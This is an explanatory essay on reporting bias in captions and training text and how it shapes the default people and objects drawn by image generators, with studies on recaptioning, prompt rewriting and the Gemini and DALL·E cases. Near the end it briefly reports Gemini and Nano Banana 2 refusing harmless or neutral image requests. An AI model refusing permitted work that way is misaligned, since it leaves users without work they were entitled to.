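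This study is especially useful because it includes prompts with no label. For each marked group, Tan and colleagues took the 20 words that most distinguished its feedback, then measured what share of the feedback those words made up under each prompt. The percentages below combine their baseline averages with the changes they estimated, and the comparison label is "White" for race and "male" for gender:

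| Word list | No label | Comparison label | Marked label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% |

In every row, the feedback for students with no label was closer to the feedback for white or male students than to the feedback for the marked group. This is what one would expect if the models treat an unspecified student as white and male, but they may instead have given ordinary feedback that makes no assumption about race.

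The label "White" also increased the use of words typical of feedback for Black students by about a third, compared with a prompt that didn't mention race. Tan and colleagues suggest that any mention of race leads models to write more about identity. When they used only names associated with different groups, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

### Why swapping labels isn't a fair comparison

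Many tests for bias take a sentence, replace "Black" with "white" and check whether the model's answer changes. Writers rarely call anyone white, so the second sentence is less ordinary than the first and the comparison is not entirely fair. Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Reevaluating Bias Detection in Language Models*, found that such tests can produce strange results.

Researchers trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT and Llama 2 families to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative, then tested them on sentences with a gap for an ethnic label, such as "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage." For each group, they measured how often the models wrongly called a positive or neutral sentence negative, and subtracted the average for all groups. Most models made this error clearly more often than average on sentences about white people. Taken at face value, this would mean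 that the models are prejudiced against white people.

Kohankhaki and colleagues instead suggest that reporting bias distorts the test. Text about white people usually doesn't mention their race, so a sentence that does is unlike most of the model's training text. They cite earlier results that fit this explanation. The language models GPT-3 and Gopher generally produced more negative text about "white" people than about people of unspecified ethnicity. The text about people of unspecified ethnicity may be the better guide to how the models portray white people.

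This is still a hypothesis, and the label's rarity can't fully explain the result. The tests also included labels such as "Alaska Native", which must be much rarer in text than "white", yet sentences about white people stood out more. The contexts in which writers use "white" may matter more than how often they use it. If they mostly call people white when discussing racism or conflict, a model could learn to associate the label with negative text. Reporting bias would still contribute, because the many ordinary descriptions of white people would lack the label.

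Explicit labels can also raise bias scores in other tests. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) measured how strongly language models associate words from Straattaal, a way of speaking Dutch that draws on several languages, with particular groups of names. Explicitly naming the language varieties and ethnic groups raised scores by an average of 0.36 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1.

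The problem affects the self-descriptions, but not the animal stories or the nurse stories with no opening words, because those stories' prompts don't state a gender. The self-description prompts state "a white man" as explicitly as "a Black woman", so the results show how models treat the two labels, but not how they would treat a person with no label. In the essay study, labelling a student "Black" raised the share of distinctive words by 1.87 percentage points compared with no label, but by only 1.52 compared with the label "White". Using white students as the baseline would therefore understate the effect by about a fifth.

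*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for a daughter or a son. Stories for sons used 8.5% more words about agency, such as taking action and achieving things, and 6.7% fewer words about warmth and connection. The study had no baseline prompt asking for a story for "my child", so the results can't show whether the models' default bedtime story is closer to those for sons or those for daughters.

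The best choice of baseline may also depend on the language. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt stated one fact about the main character, such as their religion, and the researchers recorded which other traits the models added. People in the United Kingdom then rated whether the resulting associations were harmful. For each language, the researchers listed the identities they considered unmarked and those they considered protected minorities. Models generally produced fewer harmful associations about a group in languages where it was unmarked, and more where it was a minority.

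Christians were the main exception, attracting more harmful associations in the seven languages where the researchers considered them unmarked than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Le Jeune and colleagues think that the label evokes a particular stigmatised group, such as working-class immigrants from Latin America in English stories. Part of the reason may be that it is unusual to mention the religion at all. Where most people are Christian, a writer who says that someone is Christian probably has a particular kind in mind. Comparing these stories with ones that leave religion unstated would show how much of the effect comes from the label.

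## Can better captions and training methods correct the data?

When asked, people readily supply the information that captions usually lack, and developers can now use a model to recaption hundreds of millions of pictures. Both methods can teach a model more about what pictures show. Correcting the model's defaults is harder, because the new captions would have to state an attribute as often in unmarked cases as in marked ones.

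In the invented example with 400 female and 600 male doctors, writers stated the sex of 50% of the women and 5% of the men. If they had stated it for 50% of both, 200 women and 300 men would have captions that state their sex, and the other 200 women and 300 men would have captions that just say "doctor". Women would make up 40% of each group, as they do of all the pictures, and both errors would disappear. If writers never stated the sex, women would also make up 40% of the pictures captioned "doctor", but the model would have no captions from which to learn what "female doctor" means.

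Mentioning each value equally often doesn't help when captions rarely mention any of them, as with "left of" and "right of". Models need more examples of these phrases.

### Is it there, or is it worth saying?

Misra and colleagues kept the captions and changed what a model learns from them. An ordinary image classifier trained on captions learns whether a person would mention something, so it may give "yellow" a low score for a picture of bananas. They split that prediction into two questions, whether the thing is in the image and whether a person would mention it:

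P(mentioned | image) = P(present | image) × P(mentioned | present, image) + P(absent | image) × P(mentioned | absent, image)

Suppose the network assigns a 98% probability to the bananas in an image being yellow and estimates a 5% chance that a caption writer would mention it. If we ignore the second half of the formula, which covers mistaken mentions, the predicted probability of the word "yellow" is about 5%. For a yellow scooter, the network might assign the same probability to the colour but estimate an 80% chance of a mention, which raises the prediction to about 78%. Both predictions can match the captions while the network still classifies the bananas as yellow.

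The training data contains only the captions, so nobody tells the network what is present but unmentioned. For the first half of the training, Misra and colleagues made the network assume that people mention everything present and nothing else. They then let it learn when people mention things. The table shows mean average precision, which is 100 if a model ranks every image with a given label above every image without it:

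| Test | Ordinary training | New method, "would a person mention it?" | New method, "is it there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 common words in COCO captions | 34.0 | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| 73 kinds of object fully labelled in COCO | 63.7 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| 1,000 common tags on Flickr photographs | 5.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

The score on Flickr nearly doubled, but that test used the tags users had chosen for their own photographs, so it measures how well the method predicts people's tags. Only the second row tests how well it recognizes what is in the pictures, and the gain there was 3.1 points. A network trained on the full object labels scored 76.3, so the method closed about a quarter of the gap to that score. The two answers scored almost the same in that row, so most of the gain came from training with the split rather than from using the answer about what is in the picture.

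The method worked much less well when the chance of a mention was the same for every image. This version scored 34.3 at predicting which COCO words a person would mention, barely above ordinary training. The full version could learn that a fence is worth mentioning when it stands between a bear and a person, but usually not at a football match. It also learned that people mention the colour of a pink sheep but not that of a pumpkin.

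This works without clean labels, which is somewhat surprising because captions alone don't determine the two answers. A 5% chance of the word "yellow" could mean that the bananas are certainly yellow and writers rarely say so, or that they are probably not yellow. Other pictures presumably resolve the ambiguity. Yellow paint and yellow peel look alike, and people do mention the paint, so the simplest way to fit all the captions is to recognise the colour in both and treat bananas as a case where people rarely mention it.

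This reasoning also suggests that the method would fail if people never mention something, because the network would have no examples from which to learn to recognise it. It would also struggle if the visual features that identify something are the same ones that predict whether people leave it out. Caption writers in COCO used a racial term for only 0.03% of white people, and the network can't learn what "white" means for a person from any other kind of picture. It could fit the captions equally well by predicting that nobody is white.

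A recent project also teaches models what is worth saying, although it doesn't use this formula. Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026), in *NOBODY Was There*, studied captions for photographs without people, such as one of a laid table. Captions by 22 open vision-language models mentioned a person 48.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for captions by people. The researchers had eight of the models write two captions for each of many such photographs, one as usual and one without mentioning people, and then choose the better one. The models often chose the caption that didn't mention people. Further training on 5,844 such choices, about a quarter of them for photographs that did show people, reduced mentions of absent people to about the human rate, and the models still mentioned people who were visible.

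Telling one model not to mention absent people removed only about 30% of the mentions, while the training removed more than 80%. But Madinei and colleagues wanted models to agree with human captions, and pursuing the same aim for race or the colour of bananas would reproduce people's omissions.

### Asking people for more

Kamath and colleagues tested whether instructions can change what people mention. They took 100 random COCO images and had online workers caption them under one of four sets of instructions. Three came from earlier datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for positions, counts, negation and time. Captions had to be at least eight words long but could be as long as the writer liked. The table shows the percentage of captions that really expressed each kind of information:

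| Instructions | Positions | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (asks for counts and positions) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| Molmo (asks for counts and positions) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Kamath and colleagues (asks for all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The increases in negation and time are far too large to be due to chance. They count against the idea that captions lack this information because it is hard to put into words. The smaller differences are less certain because each row has only 100 captions. For example, the rise in positions from 8% to 14% could easily be due to chance.

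Kamath and colleagues conclude that asking for one kind of information in captions doesn't produce another. The results for time clearly support this, since it stayed at 0% or 1% when the instructions asked only for counts and positions. The evidence from negation is less clear, because it reached 12% under Molmo's instructions, which hadn't asked for it.

Requiring longer captions wasn't enough either, because workers used the extra words for things they were already inclined to mention. When workers recaptioned 50 of the images under COCO's instructions, but with a minimum of 50 words, positions appeared in 10 captions and counts in 25, about double the earlier rates. Negation and time didn't appear at all.

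None of these instructions targeted typical properties. A developer could equalise mention rates by asking writers to give the colour of every object they name, or to describe everyone's skin tone or nobody's. A general request for more detail leaves writers to decide which objects' colours and which people's skin tones to mention.

The researchers couldn't afford to collect a full training set with their instructions, so they used substitute data to test the effect on counting. They trained the larger LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share as in the data collected with their instructions. Its score on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same number of ordinary LLaVA examples, 6.9% of which involved counting, raised it to only 50.7%.

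This result is only suggestive. The difference of 3.7 points amounts to about 19 of the 507 test pictures, few enough that chance could explain much of it. The counting examples also came from TallyQA, an existing set of questions about numbers of objects, rather than from captions people wrote under the new instructions. The researchers chose 1,000 examples for each number from two to ten, the range the test covers, whereas the numbers in captions would mostly have gone no higher than two.

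### Letting a model write the captions

Recaptioning replaces the original captions of training images with new ones, usually longer and written by a model. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) describes an early version. The researchers collected 100 detailed captions from people, trained a captioning model on them, used that model to recaption the training images and then trained an image generator on the result. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 made the practice popular, and *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard for image generators.

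Recent generators often learn from several captions per picture. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that most developers now use captions at several levels of detail, because long captions teach a model more but users write short prompts. LongCat-Image trains on its most detailed captions 65% of the time and on captions that only name what is in the picture 5% of the time. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) also uses structured captions, with separate entries for the subject, background and style. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) kept an image's original web text when it matched the picture well and replaced it otherwise. *i1* (2026) reports better results with five machine-written captions per image than with one, especially when images were scarce.

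Short captions could help with defaults. If the shortest caption for every picture of a doctor is just "doctor", then the word is paired with the same mix of people that appears in the pictures. The benefit disappears if the captioning model writes "doctor" for men and "female doctor" for women. Developers could easily check this by counting how often the short captions mention an attribute such as gender for each group.

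The captioning model BLIP mentioned race for up to 36% of the Asian people in standardised portraits and for none of the white people. If a generator were trained on captions with those rates, the odds that a person is Asian rather than white would be about a third lower among images whose captions don't mention race than in the whole dataset. Replacing COCO's captions with captions like these would therefore increase the error, because COCO's writers hardly ever mention race.

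Longer captions can also introduce new differences in what they mention. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, compared COCO's captions with three sets of machine-enriched captions for COCO images. For each kind of object, they measured how often captions mentioned it in pictures of men and in pictures of women. The last column gives the average gap between the two:

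| Captions | Share of objects mentioned | Gap between men's and women's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (written by people) | 42.6% | 7.0 points |
| CapsFusion | 44.6% | 7.6 points |
| FuseCap | 59.4% | 9.9 points |
| ShareGPT4V | 61.7% | 24.9 points |

ShareGPT4V's captions, written by OpenAI's GPT-4 with vision, mentioned handbags much more often in pictures of men than of women, whereas captions written by people showed almost no difference. This looks like reporting bias, since a handbag is less expected with a man, though one object isn't enough to be sure. Hirota and colleagues warn against making captions more descriptive in general, but their table doesn't fully support this. FuseCap mentioned nearly as many objects as ShareGPT4V with a much smaller gap between men and women, so the gap seems to depend more on how a model writes captions than on how much it writes.

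More detailed captions also contain more mistakes. A fifth of ShareGPT4V's captions named at least one object that wasn't in the image, as did 9.2% of FuseCap's. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) reports that both accuracy and completeness help an image generator follow its prompts, but that accuracy matters more. A caption that guesses a detail wrongly may therefore be worse than one that leaves it out.

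Kamath and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Vision-language models are bad at positions and negation partly because their training captions lack them, and these models then write poor captions for training the next ones. The problem may shrink as captioning models improve, since some had almost solved the position test by 2024. But a model that can tell left from right may still leave positions out of its captions.

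Instructions affect machine-written captions as they do human ones. *Mage-VL* (2026), which presents a vision-language model, found that caption quality depended strongly on the captioner's instructions, and repeatedly revised them with the help of other models and human checks. *MONET* (2026), which presents a public collection of captioned images, instead used four captioners with minimal instructions such as "Describe this image", which leaves the choice of what to mention to each model's habits. *FineViT* (2026) divided the work among three captioners to avoid the bias of any single one. This can even out the quirks of individual models, but it can't correct an omission that all three learned from human text.

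Oh and colleagues argue that every set of captioning instructions introduces some bias. In two public collections, nearly all the machine-written captions opened with a phrase like "The image shows", which users rarely put in a prompt. They told their own captioner to write the way users do, starting with the main subject. They compared these captions with ones the same captioner wrote when simply asked for detail. They cut all captions to 64 words and had other models check each claim against the picture. Their instructions added 3.0 to 3.6 correct claims per caption.

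Their audit measures how much detail captions include and whether it is accurate, but not whether captions include the same details equally often for different groups. Imitating users could bring some omissions back, because users also leave out whatever they consider normal. The safest design might be to write two captions for each picture, one that always states an attribute such as gender and one that never does. Both sets would then describe the same mix of people, and the generator could still learn to follow a request for a female doctor.

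### Changing the pictures as well

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reporting Bias in Visual-Language Datasets*, created new pictures to go with their new captions. Their method, BiAug, works as follows:

1. A language model reads a caption and suggests up to five objects that might be visible.
2. An object detector checks which of them are in the picture, including ones the caption didn't mention.
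3. The language model describes each object in two contrasting ways, such as "a blue boat" and "a red boat", and adds each description to the caption.
4. An image generator repaints the object to match each description.

The two resulting pictures differ mainly in one property, so a contrastive model such as CLIP can't match them to their captions just by recognising a boat.

BiAug generated 922,000 new examples from about 288,000 captioned images, and 586,000 of them passed a quality filter. The researchers then tested how often CLIP ranked the right COCO image first for a caption. The original CLIP scored 33.1%, compared with 34.6% after extra training on the unaltered images and 35.6% after training with BiAug. The improvement was clearer on tests that swapped attributes between objects, such as "the paved road and the white house" and "the white road and the paved house". Without the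 filter, errors from the various tools accumulated and the advantage disappeared.

BiAug helps a model separate objects from their properties, but it doesn't teach the model which properties are usual. A collection with equal numbers of red and blue boats doesn't show how common each colour is among real boats. Applied to bananas, the method could teach a model to recognise a blue one while weakening its evidence that most are yellow. That may be worthwhile for a model that matches pictures with captions, but not for a generator that has to choose a colour when the prompt doesn't give one.

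### What writers take for granted

Text has no pictures to recaption, but it contains clues to what its writers consider normal. Gordon and Van Durme suggested that programs collecting common-sense knowledge should look for these clues instead of counting direct statements:

- **Presuppositions**, which a speaker assumes rather than asserts. Hardly anyone writes that people have two legs, but "Both my legs hurt" takes it for granted.
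- **Disappointed expectations**. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses often break, and "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that people normally sleep every day.
- **Implied contrasts**. A writer who mentions that a tree had no branches probably thinks that trees usually have them.

People mention what departs from the norm. This habit causes the bias, but it also produces these clues, because a remark about a departure shows where the norm is. Some clues reveal more than others. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that pencils aren't always blue, but not that they are usually yellow. Incidental mentions can also be skewed. Gordon and Van Durme found more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed".

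They also describe work at Oregon State University that resembles Misra and colleagues' method. Writers seldom mention that a Canadian citizen was born in Canada, but they do write "an Egyptian-born Canadian". A program that accounts for this can treat a missing birthplace as weak evidence that someone was born in their country of citizenship, instead of learning only from stated birthplaces.

Another approach is to look for writers who assume less knowledge. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) looked for 4,245 basic facts, such as that alligators are long and green, in 496 books for children aged one to six. The books stated such facts about three times as often per sentence as ordinary web text, and five times as often per word. Books for children of about 12 to 14 hardly differed from web text, as one would expect if authors stop explaining what their readers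 already know.

The researchers then gave BERT, an early language model, extra training on these books and had it fill in missing words. On one set of basic facts, its first guess was right 10.6% of the time, up from 9.1%, even though the children's books contained only 2 megabytes of text. Extra training on general web text lowered the score to 7.8%. However, the books slightly lowered the scores on another set of facts and barely changed how highly BERT ranked the most typical ones.

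Part of the gain may also come from style rather than knowledge. Given "Bears ___", the original BERT predicted "Club" and various fragments of words, as if "Bears" were not the start of a sentence. After the extra training, it predicted "bite", "eat" and "walk", but also "sing", "dance" and "kiss". Children's books state obvious facts more often, but they have their own reporting bias.

### The imbalance that remains

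Making captions mention race equally often for every group can't correct an imbalance in the images themselves. In COCO, it would hardly change the share of darker-skinned people among images whose captions omit race, so a generator trained on the corrected captions would still draw mostly lighter-skinned people.

Developers can change the mix of training pictures by collecting others or by showing some to the model more often. They can also train the finished generator to produce a different mix. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) does the latter with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the outputs that developers want. In one example, the generator FLUX.1-dev drew 16 pictures of a bookkeeper before this training and 16 after it. Software classified 12 of the people in the first set as white and 4 as Latino.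 In the second set, it classified 7 as white, 3 as Asian, 3 as Latino, 2 as Black and 1 as Indian. The number of men rose from 3 to 9.

Such training can also make a generator add people nobody asked for. The researchers checked for this in another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, with 80 prompts for objects, landscapes and other scenes without people. People appeared in 2.2% of the pictures before the training and 1.6% after it. The method works whatever caused the original default, so developers don't need to find out how much of it came from the captions. But it rewards variety only in the attributes they have listed, here five racial groups and two genders, and not in others such as age.

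## Can defaults be corrected at the time of use, and what should replace them?

Developers can change an image generator's defaults by changing the prompts it receives. This avoids the expense of retraining, but results have been mixed. It works best when developers have already worked out which details a prompt leaves open and which the context determines. Google failed to distinguish these correctly in February 2024 and had to suspend Gemini's generation of pictures of people.

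### Who fills in a short prompt?

Many image services pass a user's prompt through a language model before it reaches the image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how, in ChatGPT, GPT-4 turned a vague request into a more detailed prompt and sent that to DALL·E 3. The generator then treated the added details as part of the request.

A language model can add a person's sex or age without being told to. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) had a small open model expand occupation names into scene descriptions. "A cab driver" became a man with a weathered face, "a home health aide" became a woman in her late 40s, and "an agricultural scientist" became a middle-aged man with a neat beard. In such cases the language model's defaults, rather than the generator's, decide what the user left open.

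Other systems never write out a longer prompt. Qwen-Image, for example, uses a language model to turn the user's words into lists of numbers that guide the generator. The developer also gives the language model a system prompt, a standing instruction that users don't normally see. In it, the developer asks for details such as colour, shape and texture, and doesn't mention people.

### How much do system prompts matter?

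Park and colleagues tested eight image generators, four of which use language models in one of these ways. They wrote 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail, from "a botanist" to a long description of a scene, and generated ten pictures for each. A vision-language model classified the people in the pictures by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The bias score ranged from 0, when every category had an equal share, to 1, for the greatest possible imbalance. It excluded any attribute that the prompt stated.

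On average, the generators with language models had higher bias scores at every level of detail, but the difference was small and depended on the judge. When GPT-4o classified the pictures, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has no language model, scored 0.886, while SANA1.5, which has one, scored 0.859. The generators also differ in their training data and design, so this comparison can't show that the language models caused the difference.

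Changing only the system prompt is a better test:

| System prompt | Bias score, Qwen-Image | Bias score, SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's default | 0.902 | 0.876 |
| None | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| Written for each request by FairPro | 0.844 | 0.790 |

Removing the system prompt hardly changed the scores, so the developers' instructions seem to explain very little of the imbalance. Park and colleagues consider the instructions more important, partly because the demographic details in the language models' decoded text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time. But this isn't strong evidence, because if the text and the pictures each showed men 80% of the time, they would agree about gender 68% of the time by chance.

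Park and colleagues propose FairPro, which prompts the language model to identify stereotypes a request might evoke, then write a new system prompt that encourages variety in whatever the user left open. For "a female data engineer", it should keep the gender and vary traits the user didn't specify. FairPro made image generation 5% slower for Qwen-Image and 23% slower for SANA1.5.

Tailoring the instruction to the request seems essential. For prompts that named only an occupation, a fairness instruction written without seeing the request slightly raised the bias score, from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA1.5. FairPro, which tailors the instruction, lowered the scores to 0.804 and 0.746. These scores are still far from an equal mix. The main set of prompts covers only occupations, so it doesn't test whether FairPro would also add variety where the context rules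 it out.

### Rewriting and steering

Dai and colleagues tested two other ways to weaken Qwen-Image's defaults, using the 1,831 neutral prompts they had selected because they evoked stereotypes. In prompt rewriting, a language model rewords the prompt to make the picture less stereotypical. In embedding steering, the prompt stays the same but the software changes its embeddings, the numbers that represent it:

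new embeddings = embeddings of the prompt + α × (embeddings of the opposite − embeddings of the stereotype)

For "a mover helping with relocation", the stereotype text might be "a man mover helping with relocation" and the opposite text "a woman mover helping with relocation". Subtracting one from the other leaves roughly the difference between a man and a woman, and α sets how strongly to apply it. The results below use α = 2.

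Both methods need to know which stereotype to counter. Dai and colleagues either supplied the right one, had software look for the closest match in a list, or gave no information. They rated each picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype and checked whether it still fitted the prompt. A picture that didn't fit scored 0, and one that did scored 100 × (1 − rating / 5). The table shows the averages, with the best steering method for each kind of information:

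| Information about the stereotype | Method | Stereotype rating | Pictures that fit the prompt | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No change | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| None | Rewriting | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
| Found in the list | Rewriting | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
| Found in the list | Steering | 2.56 | 69.3% | 29.1 |
| Supplied | Rewriting | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |
| Supplied | Steering | 1.99 | 67.5% | 36.9 |

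The combined score rose by up to 9.5 points when the researchers supplied the stereotype, but by at most 2.9 when the software had to find it in a list. The software found the right entry for only 40% of the prompts, even though the list contained every stereotype in the test. When the researchers removed the right entry, no method beat the unchanged generator. For a prompt about an army commander, the stereotype was that commanders are intimidating rather than kind, but the closest remaining entry was about smart and scruffy clothes.

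Even the 9.5 points may overstate the benefit. When a different model judged a sample of the pictures, none of the methods improved the combined score significantly. The score also rewards pictures that show the opposite of the stereotype, so a generator that drew a woman for every mover could score 100 while having a new default as strong as the old one.

### From DALL·E 2 to Gemini

Companies were adjusting defaults this way before these studies. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts such as "firefighter", which describe a person without stating race or gender. Users became 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This shows that they noticed the change, but not whether they wanted it. OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked, and NBC News' *No quick fix* reported that some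 users suspected the software was secretly adding words such as "female" or "Black" to their prompts.

OpenAI disclosed more about DALL·E 3 in 2023. Early testers' pictures had mostly shown people who were white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT to describe people more diversely when it expanded a prompt. OpenAI acknowledged that early versions sometimes went too far, adding people to scenes or giving human characteristics to things that weren't human.

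Longer prompts may have escaped this correction. Ferreira (2025), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, had ChatGPT write 80 short scenes without demographic details about pastors, rappers, judges and poets, then illustrate them with DALL·E 3. The main figure was male in 76 pictures and white in 72. Women appeared in the background of 60. Ferreira suggests the detailed prompts bypassed OpenAI's diversity measures. The study had no short prompts for comparison, but the explanation is plausible because OpenAI's system added details only to prompts that seemed to lack them.

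Google's Gemini made the opposite mistake, adding variety where it didn't belong. It generated pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white Founding Fathers of the United States, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on 22 February 2024, three weeks after launching the feature. Writing for Google the next day, Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases that clearly shouldn't show one. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning added hidden words to prompts or changed the model itself.

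People leave race out of a prompt for different reasons. Someone who asks for "a firefighter" may not have a particular race in mind. Someone who asks for the Founding Fathers doesn't need to state their race because it is common knowledge, just as a speaker doesn't need to call an ordinary banana yellow. A rule that adds variety whenever race is missing treats both prompts the same way. It fills in a detail that the firefighter prompt left open, but it also adds a marked value to the Founding Fathers that contradicts what the user meant.

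### What do the companies say now?

Google began bringing back pictures of people in August 2024, with a newer generator called Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements and more testing, but not what mix of people the generator should draw when a prompt leaves this open. Gemini had earlier added unwanted variety to pictures where history determined who should appear. In Balestri's audit of a newer Gemini model, software labelled nobody as Black or Asian, so there was very little variety even though the prompts left room for it.

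OpenAI published measurements in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which compares DALL·E 3 with the image generator built into GPT-4o. The first four rows of the table are for prompts about one person, such as "a doctor":

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts with more than one gender in 20 pictures | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts with more than one race in 20 pictures | 52% | 85% |
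| Expected people where the context fixes the answer | 92% | 97% |

The last row gives results for prompts such as "the founding fathers", which test for Gemini's mistake. By these measures, the newer generator was better both at varying people and at not varying them when it would be wrong to. But for more than half of the prompts, all 20 of its pictures still showed the same gender. Showing more than one gender is also an easy test to pass, since a generator that drew men 95% of the time would include at least one woman in 64% of sets of 20.

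OpenAI's stated aim has changed too. In 2022, it wanted DALL·E 2 to reflect the world's population. In 2023, it acknowledged that DALL·E 3's mix of people might not match that of any particular region. By 2025, it said its data did not imply a single correct balance, and it hoped to eventually adapt images to each user's location.

OpenAI's recent reports don't include comparable figures. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking mode" that develops a basic prompt before drawing, so a language model can again fill in details the user left open. Neither that report nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, measures the race or gender of the people in the pictures.

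### Is every unrequested detail a hallucination?

One option is for generators to add nothing in place of the current defaults. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, propose that any attribute, object or relation that a prompt neither states nor implies should count as a hallucination. Their examples include a doctor who is always a man in a white coat, a wedding cake that is always white and tiered, and oranges in "a bowl of apples". Most tests miss such additions because they check only whether a picture contains what the user asked for.

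Counting every detail the prompt didn't ask for as a hallucination works well for objects, because a generator can leave out oranges that the prompt didn't mention. It works less well for attributes. A photorealistic doctor has to appear to be some age, so if the prompt doesn't give an age, every such picture contains a hallucination under a strict reading of the rule.

Kasaei and Rohban's own examples suggest a better version of the idea, which is to judge how often a model produces the default, rather than any single picture, when the attribute is one that a picture has to show. Most of their examples describe what a model does "consistently" or "always". One picture of a male doctor isn't an error, but a thousand pictures of doctors without a single woman show an assumption that the prompt didn't contain.

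### What should a default match?

There are at least six standards for a good default, and they give different results for a doctor, a wedding and a banana:

| Standard | "A doctor" | "A wedding" | "A banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the world | The mix of people among the world's doctors | Probably an Asian wedding more often than not | Yellow or green, depending on whether bananas still on the plant count |
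| Match the user's setting | The mix among local doctors | Local customs | Yellow, as in most shops |
| Give each group an equal share | Half women, with equal numbers from each racial group | Unclear, because there is no agreed list of kinds of wedding | Yellow only one time in eleven, if there are eleven colours |
| Vary across samples | Different people in different pictures | Different customs in different pictures | Mostly yellow, with some differences in ripeness |
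| Stay silent | "The doctor" in text, or a stick figure | "The couple" in text, or two rings on a table | "The banana" in text, or a line drawing |
| Ask | Only if the picture is for a particular purpose | Usually | Almost never |

**Matching the world** is the easiest standard to justify but often the hardest to apply. As Ferreira points out, a technology conference in Silicon Valley and one in Nairobi would have different mixes of people, so the phrase "a technology conference" has no single correct mix. Even with good statistics, this standard reproduces existing inequalities, though it would still correct some large errors. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* recounts a 2023 Bloomberg finding that only 7% of the doctors Stable Diffusion drew were women, compared with 39% of doctors in the United States.

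**Matching the user's setting** would make the default doctor different in Nairobi and Oslo. This is closer to how people talk, because the unmarked case depends on the community. But location is a poor guide to an individual. An Indian couple in Oslo who asked for a wedding might get a Norwegian one. The service would also treat the local majority as the normal case, much as current generators treat white people.

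**Equal shares** depend on how the groups are listed. Park and colleagues used seven ethnic categories, including Asian people and Pacific Islanders. Equal shares would therefore show as many Pacific Islanders as Asian people, who make up more than half of humanity. That would be a strange target for a generator, and equal shares would make even less sense for objects such as bananas. Park and colleagues used the standard because it is simple and common in earlier research, and they regard the right mix as an open question that depends on context.

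**Variation** avoids the need for an exact target, but someone who asks for one picture won't see it. The details also have to fit together, because a generator that varied the clothes, the building and the ceremony separately could draw a wedding that belongs to no tradition. The current default varies too little. When Dai and colleagues asked for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony, all four generators they tested drew a white couple.

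**Silence** suits text, where "the doctor" is a good description. In pictures, it limits the user to images such as stick figures, which few people who ask for a photograph of a doctor want. A generator can also avoid the stereotype by refusing to draw anything, but that doesn't help the user. Google's Nano Banana 2 refused some of Dai and colleagues' neutral prompts, mostly ones that concerned race, religion or profession.

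No single standard works for all three prompts because the user's silence means something different in each. Someone who asks for a banana and wants a green one will normally say so, so the generator should draw a yellow one. Someone who asks for a doctor may not care about the doctor's gender, in which case the generator should vary it. Someone who asks for a wedding may have a particular tradition in mind but forget that the prompt doesn't specify it.

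### When should a model ask?

A question is worth asking if the expected cost of a wrong guess is higher than the cost of the question:

probability that the user rejects the default × cost of a wrong picture > cost of a question

If a wrong picture annoys the user as much as four questions would, the model should ask a question when the chance that the user will reject its guess is above 25%. Asking about colour isn't worthwhile if one in ten people who ask for a banana wants a green one. The model should almost certainly ask about the couple before making a picture for a wedding invitation.

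A short prompt leaves too many details open for a model to ask about them all, so it has to work out which ones matter to the user. The same difficulty limited rewriting and steering. Settings could reduce the number of questions by letting a user state a preference once. OpenAI already points to personalisation settings as a way to control defaults.

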